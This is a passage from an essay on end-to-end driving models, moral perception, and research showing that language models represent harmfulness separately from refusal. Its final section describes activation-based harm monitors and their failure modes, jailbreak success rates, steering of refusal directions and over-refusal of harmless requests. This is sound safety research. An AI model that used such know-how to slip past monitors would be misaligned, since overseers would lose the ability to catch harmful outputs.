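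The obvious remedy is to add emergencies to the reinforcement stage, but this works only if the model sometimes does the right thing by chance. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, has the model attempt the same scene several times and compares the rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and r̄ and σᵣ are the average and spread of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely. If every attempt hits the pedestrian and earns the same reward, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the scene. If a model brakes in one of every 1,000 attempts and each group contains 16 attempts at a scene, only about 1.6% of groups would include an attempt that brakes.

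*ReactBench-AD* (2026) examined this problem in a driving model called ReCogDrive, using real scenes edited to contain a hazard. The model's attempts varied too little, and the paper concludes that just adding such scenes to the training mix is unlikely to teach the desired behaviour. Engineers could first train the model on examples of hard braking, so that later training has some braking to reinforce. They could also lower the reward as impact speed rises, so that hitting someone at 37 mph scores better than at 39, though this would still require some variation between attempts.

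A model can also learn shortcuts when cases are rare. Qwagrox gives the example of a model that learns to brake when the car ahead shows its brake lights, although the reason for braking is usually a red light further on. Similarly, a model could learn to slow down near schools only when the traffic ahead does, and then drive too fast when the road is empty. Elluswamy acknowledges this danger and says the network must learn the causes of an action, not coincidences such as moving branches.

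Emergencies are rare in driving data, and Tesla tries to collect more of them through the size of its fleet. It ships its software to 1.3 million vehicles, searches their data for unusual events and uses its simulator to insert new ones, such as a car that suddenly cuts in. More recordings add ordinary driving as well as emergencies, so engineers still have to decide how heavily to weight the emergencies in training.

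### Checking a rule that no variable carries

Waymo could trace some of its school bus violations to one error because its software had an explicit classification for a car that blocks a bus. If a network had no such classification, engineers could see that the self-driving car moved off, but they would have to run experiments to find out why.

Elluswamy replies that an end-to-end system can have extra outputs, which he compares to reasoning traces. If a car makes a mistake, engineers can check whether it recognized that the road was closed. If the extra outputs show a pedestrian and the car drives on, engineers can tell that the information reached the shared representation and the error came later. But the system can compute the car's path without using these outputs, so a correct detection on the screen doesn't guarantee that the car will stop.

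Alpamayo's written reasoning has a similar weakness. The action expert can draw on the language model's internal states for the images as well as for the text, so the explanation could mention a child while the path depends on something else. *ReactBench-AD* checks for this by replacing the text with a fixed explanation that names the inserted hazard and seeing whether the path changes.

Engineers can also test behaviour directly. Elluswamy described a case in which a Tesla came too close to a person walking a dog at night and the driver intervened. His team replayed the scene in the simulator with newer software, and the car left more room. Such a test can show that a known fault is gone, but it covers only one scene, whereas an explicit minimum distance from pedestrians would apply in every scene.

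Waymo's validation layer can enforce a rule of that kind. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai as saying that even the best models "still hallucinate", which is a reason to check their output separately. The layer still depends on a correct description of the scene, and it is better suited to rejecting a dangerous path than to detecting bias in the choice between two acceptable ones. Leaving ages out of the object list also does not ensure that Waymo's decoder ignores age, because the decoder also receives embeddings that may contain it.

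Compliance with Germany's ban on weighting people by age is especially hard to check in an end-to-end model, because the model has no separate age input. An inspector can only replace an adult in the picture with a child. If the car then leaves more room, the model may have predicted that the child would run, or it may have given the child's life more weight. The test comes closer to isolating the weight if the adult and the child are likely to move in the same way, for example if both have fallen and are lying still.

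### What researchers have found inside driving models

There is good evidence that vision-language models that might go into cars represent whether a pedestrian is present. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) rendered traffic scenes that differed in only one feature, such as whether something was present or which way it faced. They then trained linear probes on the layers of six small models, two of which were variants of the same model. The probes could read presence from the middle of the vision encoder to the last layer, but none of the models explicitly encoded orientation. Orientation matters on the road because someone facing the kerb is more likely to step off it. All the features became harder to read as distance increased.

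In some scenes, a model answered a question wrongly even though a probe could read the correct answer from its internal numbers. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, and use "perceptual failure" for cases where the information is not linearly encoded. The models they tested answered questions but did not steer. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found a similar split in models that control robots. Probes could read the models' grounding (roughly, what an instruction refers to in the scene) more than 99% of the time, and the paper places the fault later, where the models produce actions.

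Gagvani and colleagues altered the representation as well as reading it. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the query as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Groups of these features matched the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the instruction is one of the query's inputs. Their image edits are more informative. When they changed only a traffic light or a stop sign, particular features responded. Turning individual features up or down changed the planned braking and steering by predictable amounts.

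About two-thirds of the variation in these features came from the route instruction and the car's past motion alone. The camera image alone accounted for 14.3%, and its interactions with the other two inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The team paired every image with several instructions and motions, including ones that did not fit it, so the camera's share could differ in normal driving.

If engineers found a feature for pedestrians, they could turn it up to make the car brake more. But they would not know whether they had raised the network's estimate that a pedestrian was there (p in the expected-loss rule) or how much a pedestrian matters when the network chooses a path (L). Either change can produce the same behaviour, and an end-to-end model's design doesn't require it to store p and L separately.

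Other researchers change the scene instead of the network. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) added dangerous pedestrians to rendered scenes and tested seven models. Their average driving score fell from 88.8 to 47.4. This drop exaggerates how often the cars hit someone, because a collision also ends the route and so lowers route completion, which fell by 36.6 points. The score for avoiding collisions fell by 12.9 points, while the score for staying on the drivable road hardly changed.

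*ReactBench-AD* found very small reactions in the AutoVLA model. Inserting a crossing or standing pedestrian changed the measure of speed by at most 0.16 km/h at look-ahead times of up to two seconds. Inserting a car changed it by up to 0.70 km/h. Neither change is a useful response to an obstacle in the vehicle's path.

A good test also has to leave out pedestrians who require no reaction. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compares the plan a model makes with a pedestrian in the scene to the plan it makes without them, and counts only cases in which the second plan would enter the pedestrian's personal space. It rates the hazard by the braking needed to stop two metres short:

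$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{v^2}{2(d-2)}$$

Here v is the car's speed and d is the distance to the pedestrian. For very short distances, the paper replaces d − 2 with half a metre. At 10 metres per second and a distance of 20 metres, the car must brake at 2.8 m/s². A model that ignores pedestrians makes the same plan both times and scores zero for sensitivity to the hazard.

None of these studies tests whether a driving model distinguishes a child from an adult. *VLM-VPI* (2026) comes closest, but its designers wrote the distinction by hand. It uses longer braking distances for children and older people than for other adults, with four levels of braking from 0.2 to 1.0 g. Anyone can inspect and dispute those distances, which is impossible with a preference spread across a network's weights.

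Researchers could test the distinction with existing methods by rendering the same street twice, with a child in one version and an adult in the other, at the same position and speed. They could then train a probe on many such pairs and compare the planned paths.

| Can a probe tell child from adult? | Does the path change? | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The representation has lost the difference | Sharper images, or training that separates children from adults |
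| Yes | No | The difference is present but does not affect driving | Examples of careful driving near children, or a reward for it |
| Yes | Yes | The difference may affect driving | Check whether expected movement, injury or a moral weight explains it |
| No | Yes | The probe has missed something | A better probe |

The researchers would need to repeat the test with a short adult and a tall child. Otherwise, a network that responded only to height would appear to recognise children.

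## Whether people see moral features or judge them afterwards

A driving network trained as a whole need not separate its description of the street from the importance of the people in it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether human minds separate the two. Some hold that a good person sees what matters in a situation, while others hold that people perceive plain facts and then judge them by their values. Psychologists have tested a narrower claim, that moral content changes what people can see in the first fraction of a second. The first philosophical view could be true even if the psychological claim is false, since a person with perfect eyesight can fail to notice that someone nearby needs help.

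### Noticing comes before choosing

In *The Idea of Perfection*, an essay in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Iris Murdoch imagines a mother-in-law, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds his wife, D, good-hearted but unpolished, pert and tiresomely juvenile. She behaves perfectly towards D throughout, and Murdoch supposes that D has moved abroad or died, to rule out any change in M's behaviour. M then admits to herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides, "Let me look again." Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and delightfully youthful.

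Murdoch was arguing against philosophers who located moral life in choices and outward acts. On their account, hardly anything has happened in this story. Murdoch thinks M has done something morally important. Murdoch calls it attention, a word she took from Simone Weil, and means by it a just and loving look at a particular person. People can choose only among the options they see, so how they attend beforehand determines much of what they decide.

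In *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1991), Lawrence Blum describes two people, John and Joan, sitting in a subway car with no free seats. A woman stands near them holding two full shopping bags. John is aware of her, but only Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. The question of giving up his seat never occurs to John, so he makes no decision to put his own comfort ahead of hers. He may sincerely believe that people should help others when it takes little effort, but he doesn't realise that the principle applies here.

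In another of Blum's examples, a white man named Tim gets into a taxi that has just driven past a black woman and her child to reach him. Tim saw the taxi pass them, but he was simply relieved to get a ride. It occurs to him only later that the driver may have passed them because of their race.

Barbara Herman argued that even Kant's ethics, which tests principles by reason, depends on this kind of noticing. Kant's test applies to a maxim, a statement of what someone intends to do and why. A man who hasn't noticed that his plan would deceive somebody will leave the deception out of his maxim and test the wrong one. In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985), Herman proposed that people learn "rules of moral salience" growing up. These rules identify the features that need moral judgement, such as another person's pain, but do not determine what to do about them.

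An earlier essay by Herman shows why noticing one such feature may not be enough. A kind person sees someone struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum and goes to help. The helper has noticed a real need but missed the signs of a theft.

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell described virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and argued that a virtuous person's view of a situation already settles what to do. When such a person sees that a friend needs comfort, the need "silences" the attractions of a party, in McDowell's term. Those attractions no longer count as reasons at all, so the person does not weigh them against the friend's need.

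An obvious objection to McDowell is that two people can see the same need and only one act on it. He replies that a weak-willed person doesn't fully share the virtuous person's view, because desire clouds it. This makes his claim hard to test, since any failure to act becomes evidence of a failure to see. A confidence trickster is a harder case for him, since the trickster may notice a widow's loneliness sooner than her kind neighbours do and use it to rob her. Blum and Herman can easily accept this case, because neither holds that noticing determines how a person acts.

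### The case for establishing the facts first

David Hume defended the opposing view in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He held that people must know all the relevant facts of a case before they can approve or condemn, and that the verdict then comes from sentiment. R. M. Hare developed a related view in *The Language of Morals* (1952), separating what a moral word describes from what it commends. He imagined a missionary among cannibals who apply their word for "good" to bold people who collect many scalps. The missionary and the cannibals can agree on how many scalps a man has collected and still argue about whether that makes him good. If their values shaped everything they saw, they might have no agreed facts to argue from.

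Shared facts also help people correct biased perception, which is probably the best argument for this view. *Seeing Wrongness* (Toribio 2024) discusses people who sincerely believe in equality but behave in prejudiced ways without noticing that anything is wrong. Their bias affects what stands out to them, so looking again may only repeat the error. If a manager finds one job applicant "confident" and another "pushy", a colleague can write down what each said, remove the names, and ask whether the manager still sees a difference. Jeffrey wanted a similar separation between scientists' probabilities and the decisions based on them.

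The same argument raises a doubt about Murdoch's M, who may have seen D more accurately the second time or may have talked herself into liking a relative. Murdoch acknowledges that some people would call M deluded and stipulates that she is not, but real people who look again may be.

Defenders of moral perception reply that somebody has to choose which facts go into the description. John could list a hundred true things about the subway car, including the advertisements and the number of passengers, and leave out the woman's discomfort. If he reasoned only from that list, he would never consider whether to offer her his seat.

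They also doubt that moral words can be split in the way Hare suggests. If "cruel" meant a neutral description plus disapproval, a person who did not share the disapproval could learn to pick out cruel acts from the description alone. McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that this may be impossible, because cruel acts may have nothing in common that such a person could recognise. Simon Blackburn answered that funny things may share no neutral feature either, but that this doesn't prove people perceive funniness instead of merely reacting alike.

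The reply about choosing facts is the stronger one, but it has a limit. Once Joan mentions the woman's discomfort, John can check it, for instance by watching the woman shift her bags from hand to hand, without agreeing that he ought to stand up. A shared description therefore helps settle disputes about features somebody has already raised, but it does little to reveal features nobody has noticed. People need attention like Joan's to notice those.

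### Can people literally see that an act is wrong?

Some philosophers go further and hold that people can see wrongness itself. The usual test case is Gilbert Harman's 1977 example, in which someone comes across a group of youths pouring petrol on a cat and setting it alight, and seems to see at once that this is wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* discusses the idea that sight could justify this belief the way it justifies the belief that a cat is on the mat. Harman agreed that the observer need not reason consciously, but argued that the observer's moral upbringing is enough to explain the reaction, whether or not moral facts exist.

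Toribio reviews several objections to the literal view. Perceiving something requires causal contact with it, and wrongness does not seem to cause anything. Unlike pine trees, wrong acts also have no typical look. If only people with suitable moral beliefs can see the act as wrong, those beliefs seem to explain why they see it that way. A passer-by who watched the cat burn and saw nothing wrong would have a serious defect, but their eyesight could be normal.

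Martha Nussbaum's view that people perceive moral particulars before ethical principles faces a similar difficulty. Hole, in *Nussbaum on Moral Perception and the Priority of the Particular*, asks whether this perception involves inference. If it does, it looks much like a quick judgement, but without inference it is harder to defend to someone who perceives the case differently.

Vance and Werner proposed a more modest version in 2022, which Toribio examines in detail. They claim that perceptual attention is sensitive to "moral difference-makers" and that shifts of attention can change moral judgements, but not that people see wrongness. Moral difference-makers are ordinary features that make a moral difference in a particular situation, such as the colour of the light when a car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. Toribio objects that the red light stands out in this way only for someone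 who has learned what it means, so knowledge explains much of the effect. Part of Vance and Werner's evidence came from experiments with briefly shown words.

### Words shown for a twentieth of a second

In *The moral pop-out effect*, Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) flashed strings of letters on a screen and asked people whether each string was a word. Some words were moral ("kill", "should", "just") and others were not ("die", "could", "even"). The two lists matched in length and in how common the words are. Across three experiments, people identified the moral words more often than the others, but only when the strings appeared for about 40 to 60 milliseconds, close to the limit of what people can consciously see. Gantman and Van Bavel concluded that moral concerns shape basic awareness.

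Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas*, suggested that memory explains why people recognise moral words more easily. Many of the moral words were related to each other, such as "law", "crime", "guilty" and "jail", while the other words, such as "steel" and "tired", had little in common. People recognise "nurse" more easily after reading "doctor", an effect called semantic priming. Psychologists attribute this to memory because the first word makes related words easier to retrieve before the second word appears.

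Firestone and Scholl therefore repeated the experiment with words about fashion, such as "pajamas", and then with words about transport, each time mixed with unrelated words. A word appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a row of ampersands that masked it. They also ran the experiment with moral words. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception*, gave these figures the following year:

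| Category | Advantage over unrelated words | Extra benefit just after another word from the category |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion | 8.6% | 9% |
| Transport | 4.3% | 6% |
| Morality | 3.9% | 5% |

The last column measures priming directly. Seeing a word from the category on one trial helped people recognise later words from that category more than it helped with other words. The results show that a set of related words can "pop out" without any moral content. Because the word lists differed, they do not show that fashion matters more than morality.

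Gantman and Van Bavel objected that Firestone and Scholl had not assigned participants to the three categories at random. They also doubted that moral words prime each other, since "kill" and "just" have little in common. Firestone and Scholl replied that they had not claimed a difference between the categories, so random assignment did not matter. They added that words need only be related to prime each other, as "law" and "illegal" are.

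Their answers are convincing about the 2014 result, because priming can explain it without a moral explanation. Moral meaning may still add a small effect to the priming. A better comparison would give the same people a set of moral words and a set of non-moral words, with the words as closely related to each other in one set as in the other.

### Whether unsolved crimes make moral words easier to see

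In *Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception* (2016), Gantman and Van Bavel kept the words the same and changed how strongly people wanted justice. In the first experiment, 79 students looked for a minute at an advertisement showing 11 men wanted for murder, with "arrested" written across either two or eight of the faces. In the second, 85 students read an invented newspaper story about a homeless man who was stabbed to death after he came to a woman's aid. The versions differed only in the last line, which reported either that the police had caught the killer or that he was still free.

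| What people had seen | Moral words identified | Non-moral words identified | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 11 arrested | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Eight of 11 arrested | 65% | 62% | 3 |
| Killer still free | 79% | 69% | 10 |
| Killer caught | 71% | 66% | 5 |

The figures for the second experiment are for words shown for 40 to 60 milliseconds. In both experiments the gap was larger when justice had not been done. Gantman and Van Bavel argue that priming cannot explain this, because the two groups read almost identical material and then saw the same words.

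However, the first experiment fits their conclusion poorly. Students who saw more arrests identified 65% of the moral words, compared with 61% for the other students. The gap between moral and non-moral words was smaller in the group that saw more arrests because that group's advantage on non-moral words was even larger. The second experiment was the only one in which news of justice was associated with identifying fewer moral words.

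The statistical evidence is also weak, with p-values close to 0.05 for the main comparisons in both experiments. In the first experiment, the researchers added 40 students after analysing the first 39. Testing the data halfway through, and stopping there if the result is significant, raises the false-positive rate from the intended 5% to about 8%.

Gantman and Van Bavel also report that, among students who saw few arrests, the effect was present on the first trial, before any moral word could have primed another. But each student has only one first trial, and about half the strings were not words, so perhaps ten of the 38 students in that group began with a moral word. They seem to have estimated the first-trial effect from a trend across all 163 trials. If priming built up over the first few trials and then levelled off, a straight-line trend would show an effect on the first trial even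 if there was none.

A more basic difficulty is that accuracy alone cannot separate sharper vision from a stronger expectation. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{word}\mid g)}{P(\text{nonword}\mid g)} = \frac{P(g\mid\text{word})}{P(g\mid\text{nonword})}\times\frac{P(\text{word})}{P(\text{nonword})}$$

Here g is what the person glimpsed. The first factor on the right measures how well the glimpse distinguishes a word from a nonword, and the second is what the person expected beforehand. In an invented example, the first factor is 2 for a glimpse of "justice", and the second is 1 because the person expects words and nonwords equally, so the probability of a word is 67%. Sharper vision might raise the first factor to 3, which makes the probability 75%. Having just read "crime" might instead raise the second factor to 1.5, which also makes it 75%.

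Gantman and Van Bavel accept that their method cannot fully separate detection of moral words from easier access to them in memory. They suspect that memory is not the whole explanation, because it should help at every duration and their effect appeared only near the threshold. But memory could also help only near the threshold, since at 20 to 30 milliseconds people may see too little to connect with anything in memory, and at 70 to 100 milliseconds they already answered correctly 90% of the time. A nonword such as "justike" would make a better test, because sharper vision should help people reject it, while a stronger expectation of moral words should lead more of them to accept it.

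### Brain recordings and glimpsed events

Gantman, Devraj-Kizuk and colleagues (2020), in *The time-course of moral perception*, found the advantage for moral words again while recording the brain's electrical activity. Firestone and Scholl had also reproduced it, so the dispute is about its cause. According to *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025), the 2020 recordings showed a larger late response to moral words, even after the researchers controlled for how arousing and how positive or negative the words were. Researchers usually interpret this response as extra attention. The 2025 study found a similar response between 400 and 800 milliseconds after a word appeared, by which time people have normally recognised the word. It also found a stronger response at around 200 milliseconds, which it interprets as early, automatic detection of moral salience.

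Other recordings also suggest an early effect, at least in some people. In *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing* (2017), moral words produced a larger early response than neutral ones only in participants who were more sensitive to harm and care. According to the study, this response occurs before the brain processes a word's meaning. Years of concern about harm could change how people process such words, but these participants may just have read and used them more often.

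Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic detection of moral information*, measured a brain response to unexpected changes in what people see. Only immoral stimuli produced this response early, and it was equally strong whether or not the stimuli mattered to the participants' task, which is good evidence of automatic processing. But people attend more to negative information of every kind, so the response may not be specific to morality.

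In an older experiment, researchers showed a different picture to each eye, so that people saw only one picture at a time. Faces with a neutral expression stayed visible for longer if participants had earlier read that the person had done something bad, such as stealing or lying. Toribio knows of no study that has repeated this with negative information unrelated to social behaviour. Such a study would help to show whether the effect depends on the information being about morality.

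Written words are an odd material for studying moral perception, since people must learn to read "kill" before they can grasp its moral meaning. In *Moral thin-slicing*, De Freitas and Hafri (2024) showed people events only briefly and found that their snap moral judgements were more accurate than one might expect. They propose that vision quickly extracts each person's role and whether someone is being harmed, and combines this information in a form that moral judgement can use.

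Both sides can accept this result, because how fast people reach a verdict does not show whether they perceived or inferred it. A defender of moral perception can point out that the morally important features were available at a glance. An opponent can answer that roles and harm are facts, which people perceived first and then judged very quickly.

### Where moral salience could come from

The experiments establish that people identify briefly shown moral words more often than unrelated words, and that links in memory can produce such an advantage. They neither establish nor rule out that moral content changes early vision. *Morality extracted under crowding impairs face identification* (2022) called the question unsettled, and the brain recordings published since have not settled it.

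The answer would make little difference to Blum's argument, which requires only that noticing comes before deliberation, whether noticing depends on vision, attention or memory. John and Joan both had plenty of time to look at the woman with the bags, and John could see as well as Joan. An explanation based on memory even fits Herman's account, because people must remember the rules of salience they learned as children. The word experiments cast doubt only on the stronger claim that vision picks out moral features without help from memory.

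Training may matter more than the stage at which people notice moral features. Jennifer Lyn Wright argues that moral perception has a central role, and compares it with expertise, which depends on refined perception. Toribio uses Jessie Munton's idea of a salience structure, the pattern that makes some information come to mind more easily. In a prejudiced person, this pattern is unduly organised around categories such as race or gender. Toribio suggests that in a virtuous person it is organised around moral categories.

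If this is right, good noticing and prejudice work in much the same way, and a person may not be able to tell by introspection which one produced an impression. The manager who finds an applicant pushy has also noticed something. Even someone who agrees with Murdoch that moral life begins with attention therefore has a reason to compare the impression with what the applicant said.

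## Language models that represent harmfulness and refusal separately

Blum's John stays in his seat because he never notices that the woman is uncomfortable, but someone else might notice and stay seated anyway. Similarly, a language model that helps with a harmful request could have failed to represent the request as harmful, or could have represented it as harmful and helped anyway. The reply can be the same in both cases, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which failure occurred.

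In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, three fairly small open models trained to follow instructions. They concluded that the models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

### Reading a request at two points

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, that can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Chat software adds a few fixed markers after the user's request to show that the model should reply.

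Zhao and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last marker. The last token of the request is the first point at which the network has processed the whole request. The network produces the first word of its reply at the last marker, so the decision to refuse should be readable there. Since the markers are the same for every request, any difference in the activations at the last marker comes from information the network has carried over from the request.

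Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a probe trained on ordinary cases could be reading either property. The team therefore used the exceptions. They found the centre of the activations for harmful requests that a model refused, and the centre for harmless ones that it answered. They then checked which centre the model's mistakes were closer to. Zhao and colleagues report these tendencies:

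| Request | Closer to, at the end of the request | Closer to, just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The model's activations at the end of the request group by the request's harmfulness, while those just before the reply group by whether the model is about to refuse.

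The difference between two such centres gives a direction:

$$v = \frac{\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}}{\lVert \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-} \rVert}$$

Here h̄₊ and h̄₋ are the average activations for the two sets of requests, and dividing by the length of their difference makes v one unit long. If a layer had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the direction would be (1, 0), because only the first number differs. The calculation is the same for real layers, which have thousands of numbers.

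Subtracting a model's activations on harmless requests from its activations on harmful ones, both read at the end of the request, gives the harmfulness direction. The refusal direction comes from the later position. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between the two directions in Llama 2 is only about 0.1. This is an angle of about 84 degrees, and directions with nothing in common would be at 90.

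### Pushing the activations

A direction may describe a difference that the network never uses. To test this, the team added a multiple of each direction to the activations while the model was running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets how much of the direction is added. In the two-number example, adding 4 times the direction moves an average harmless request from (1, 2) to (5, 2), the average for harmful requests.

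Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so both affect behaviour. But this result doesn't distinguish them, because a model might refuse when it represents the request as harmful or when the added direction triggers refusal directly. The researchers needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would produce different words. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that recognises harm should then answer "Certainly" instead of refusing.

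| Request | Normal answer | After a push along the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness column is good evidence that adding the harmfulness direction changed how the model classified the request. If the direction merely made the model more likely to refuse, adding it should have favoured "No", but the answer changed to "Certainly".

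The refusal column is harder to interpret. The answer about the cake stays "No", and Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the model's judgement of harm is generally unchanged. But adding the refusal direction also changes the answer about the bomb from a correct "Certainly" to "No". They explain that the direction triggers words that mean refusal, and "No" is one of them. The model might therefore answer "No" about the cake whatever it represents about harm. The experiment still shows that adding the refusal direction doesn't make the model call a cake harmful. Asking for the letter A or B, and swapping their meanings half the time, would show more clearly whether the model's judgement of harm had changed.

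### Refusing what the model represents as harmless

A model may refuse a harmless request that contains an alarming word, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. The clusters suggest that the model often hasn't mistaken such a request for a harmful one, since refused harmless requests tended to lie with the other harmless requests until the model reached the markers.

If so, teaching the model to recognise harm more accurately would do little to correct these refusals. The step from recognition to reply needs fixing, as it did when Waymo's cars recognised a school bus but drove on. The reverse mismatch can also occur, when someone misusing a model gets a harmful answer even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

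### Using the harmfulness signal as a monitor

That gap suggests a safeguard, which Zhao and colleagues call Latent Guard. It ignores the reply and classifies the request from the activations at its last token. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, rebuilt it and give the recipe. For each model, it takes 100 harmful requests that the model refused, from the collections AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and 100 harmless ones that it answered, from Alpaca and XSTest. It then scores a new request x as

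$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\left[\cos(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{+}) - \cos(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{-})\right]$$

Here hₗ is the request's activations at layer ℓ, and μₗ⁺ and μₗ⁻ are the averages for the harmful and harmless examples. The sum runs over the model's L layers and its input layer. The monitor flags a request if the score is zero or more, meaning the request is on average at least as similar to the harmful examples as to the harmless ones. Running the monitor adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

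Latent Guard identified 75% of one class of disguised harmful requests to Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe content. Zhao and colleagues also found that retraining a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed its harmfulness signal. They concluded that a model's internal understanding of harm is more robust than its decision to refuse.

Developers increasingly need monitors that read activations, because a monitor that reads only text will miss more as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which sets out the plans of the Anthropic team that studies models' internals, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

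Mishra and colleagues tested the idea on 15 models from four developers, using harmful and harmless requests that they had reworded. They first asked whether a score reflects the request or the model's own decision, and used requests on which two models, A and B, disagreed:

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

The term π_AB is the chance that A's score is higher for a request A refused than for one A answered, and π_BA is the same for B. Suppose both scores measure only how harmful a request looks. If π_AB is 70%, π_BA must be 30%, because B answered every one of these requests that A refused. The total, Π, is then zero. If each score follows its own model's decision, Π is positive.

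On this test and two others, the reading at the end of the request was largely independent of each model's decision, while the reading just before the reply varied with it. These results support the separation that Zhao and colleagues found, and they cover five times as many models.

The results for Latent Guard as a safeguard were much worse. In every model, a simple classifier based on the words in the request ranked requests by harmfulness better than the original Latent Guard. Better probes at the same position only matched classifiers that used a general-purpose summary of the text. The reading at the end of the request also caught fewer harmful requests than the model refused.

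The reading just before the reply caught more harmful requests. When Mishra and colleagues set its threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused, it caught 44% of the harmful ones, while the model refused 32%. However, its advantage was larger the more closely it followed the model's decision, and part of the advantage came from refusals in unusual words, which the automatic count had recorded as answers. A monitor that depends on the model's inclination to refuse can catch near-refusals, but it can't catch requests the model is entirely willing to answer, where a monitor is most needed.

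Different test cases may explain much of the disagreement about robustness. Zhao and colleagues compared the monitor with the model's refusals on harmful requests that the model had failed to refuse, so its refusals could not catch any of them. Mishra and colleagues counted all the harmful requests, including those that the model refused and the monitor missed. The second test is more informative for anyone deciding whether to rely on such a monitor, because it covers all the requests and compares the two methods at the same number of false alarms.

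### Training the two signals to move together

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to use further training to close the gap between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, a gap that a monitor leaves in place. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and computed the harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests.

In Llama, the directions are similar around the twelfth of the model's 32 layers and diverge in later layers. The team also read the activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply. In some cases the model had not represented a request as harmful but did represent its own answer as harmful while writing it, and it continued writing.

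HARC, short for "harmfulness and refusal coupling", adds a loss for each harmful request in training:

$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

The number p_harm measures how far the activations at the end of the request point along the harmfulness direction, and p_ref measures how far the activations just before the reply point along the refusal direction. The target for both is m. If m were 0.5, a harmful request with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 would have a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training would raise the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal alone. For harmless requests, the loss pushes both signals down to zero or below. HARC applies similar losses to the reply, trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and penalises changes in how it answers harmless ones.

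The team compared HARC with other methods on four kinds of jailbreak (attempts to make a model give a harmful answer despite its training) and on the XSTest questions that sound alarming but are harmless. Ability is the average score, out of 1, on five general tests.

| Method | Llama: jailbreaks that worked | Llama: harmless requests refused | Llama: ability | Qwen: jailbreaks that worked | Qwen: harmless requests refused | Qwen: ability |
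|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 | 63.2% | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Training on refusals only | 15.7% | 23.9% | 0.647 | 25.7% | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 0.551 | 1.9% | 100% | 0.462 |
| CAST | 35.5% | 28.3% | 0.559 | 58.9% | 12.6% | 0.698 |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.670 | 13.3% | 2.6% | 0.717 |

RepBend bends activations along safety directions during training, and CAST adds a refusal direction while the model runs if a request meets a condition. RepBend stopped more jailbreaks than HARC, but by refusing nearly everything. HARC made both models refuse fewer harmless questions and more harmful ones, as one would expect if it had tied refusal more closely to harm. On a second test of needless refusals, HARC did slightly worse than the original Llama (8.1% against 7.4%) and better than the original Qwen.

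It is less certain how much of this comes from coupling. Refusal-only training used the same requests as HARC but lacked both the coupling losses and the penalty for changing harmless answers, so the penalty could account for some of the difference in needless refusals. HARC's loss also has no term that makes refusal depend on harmfulness. It raises both the harmfulness and refusal signals on harmful examples and lowers both on harmless ones, which makes the two directions more alike.

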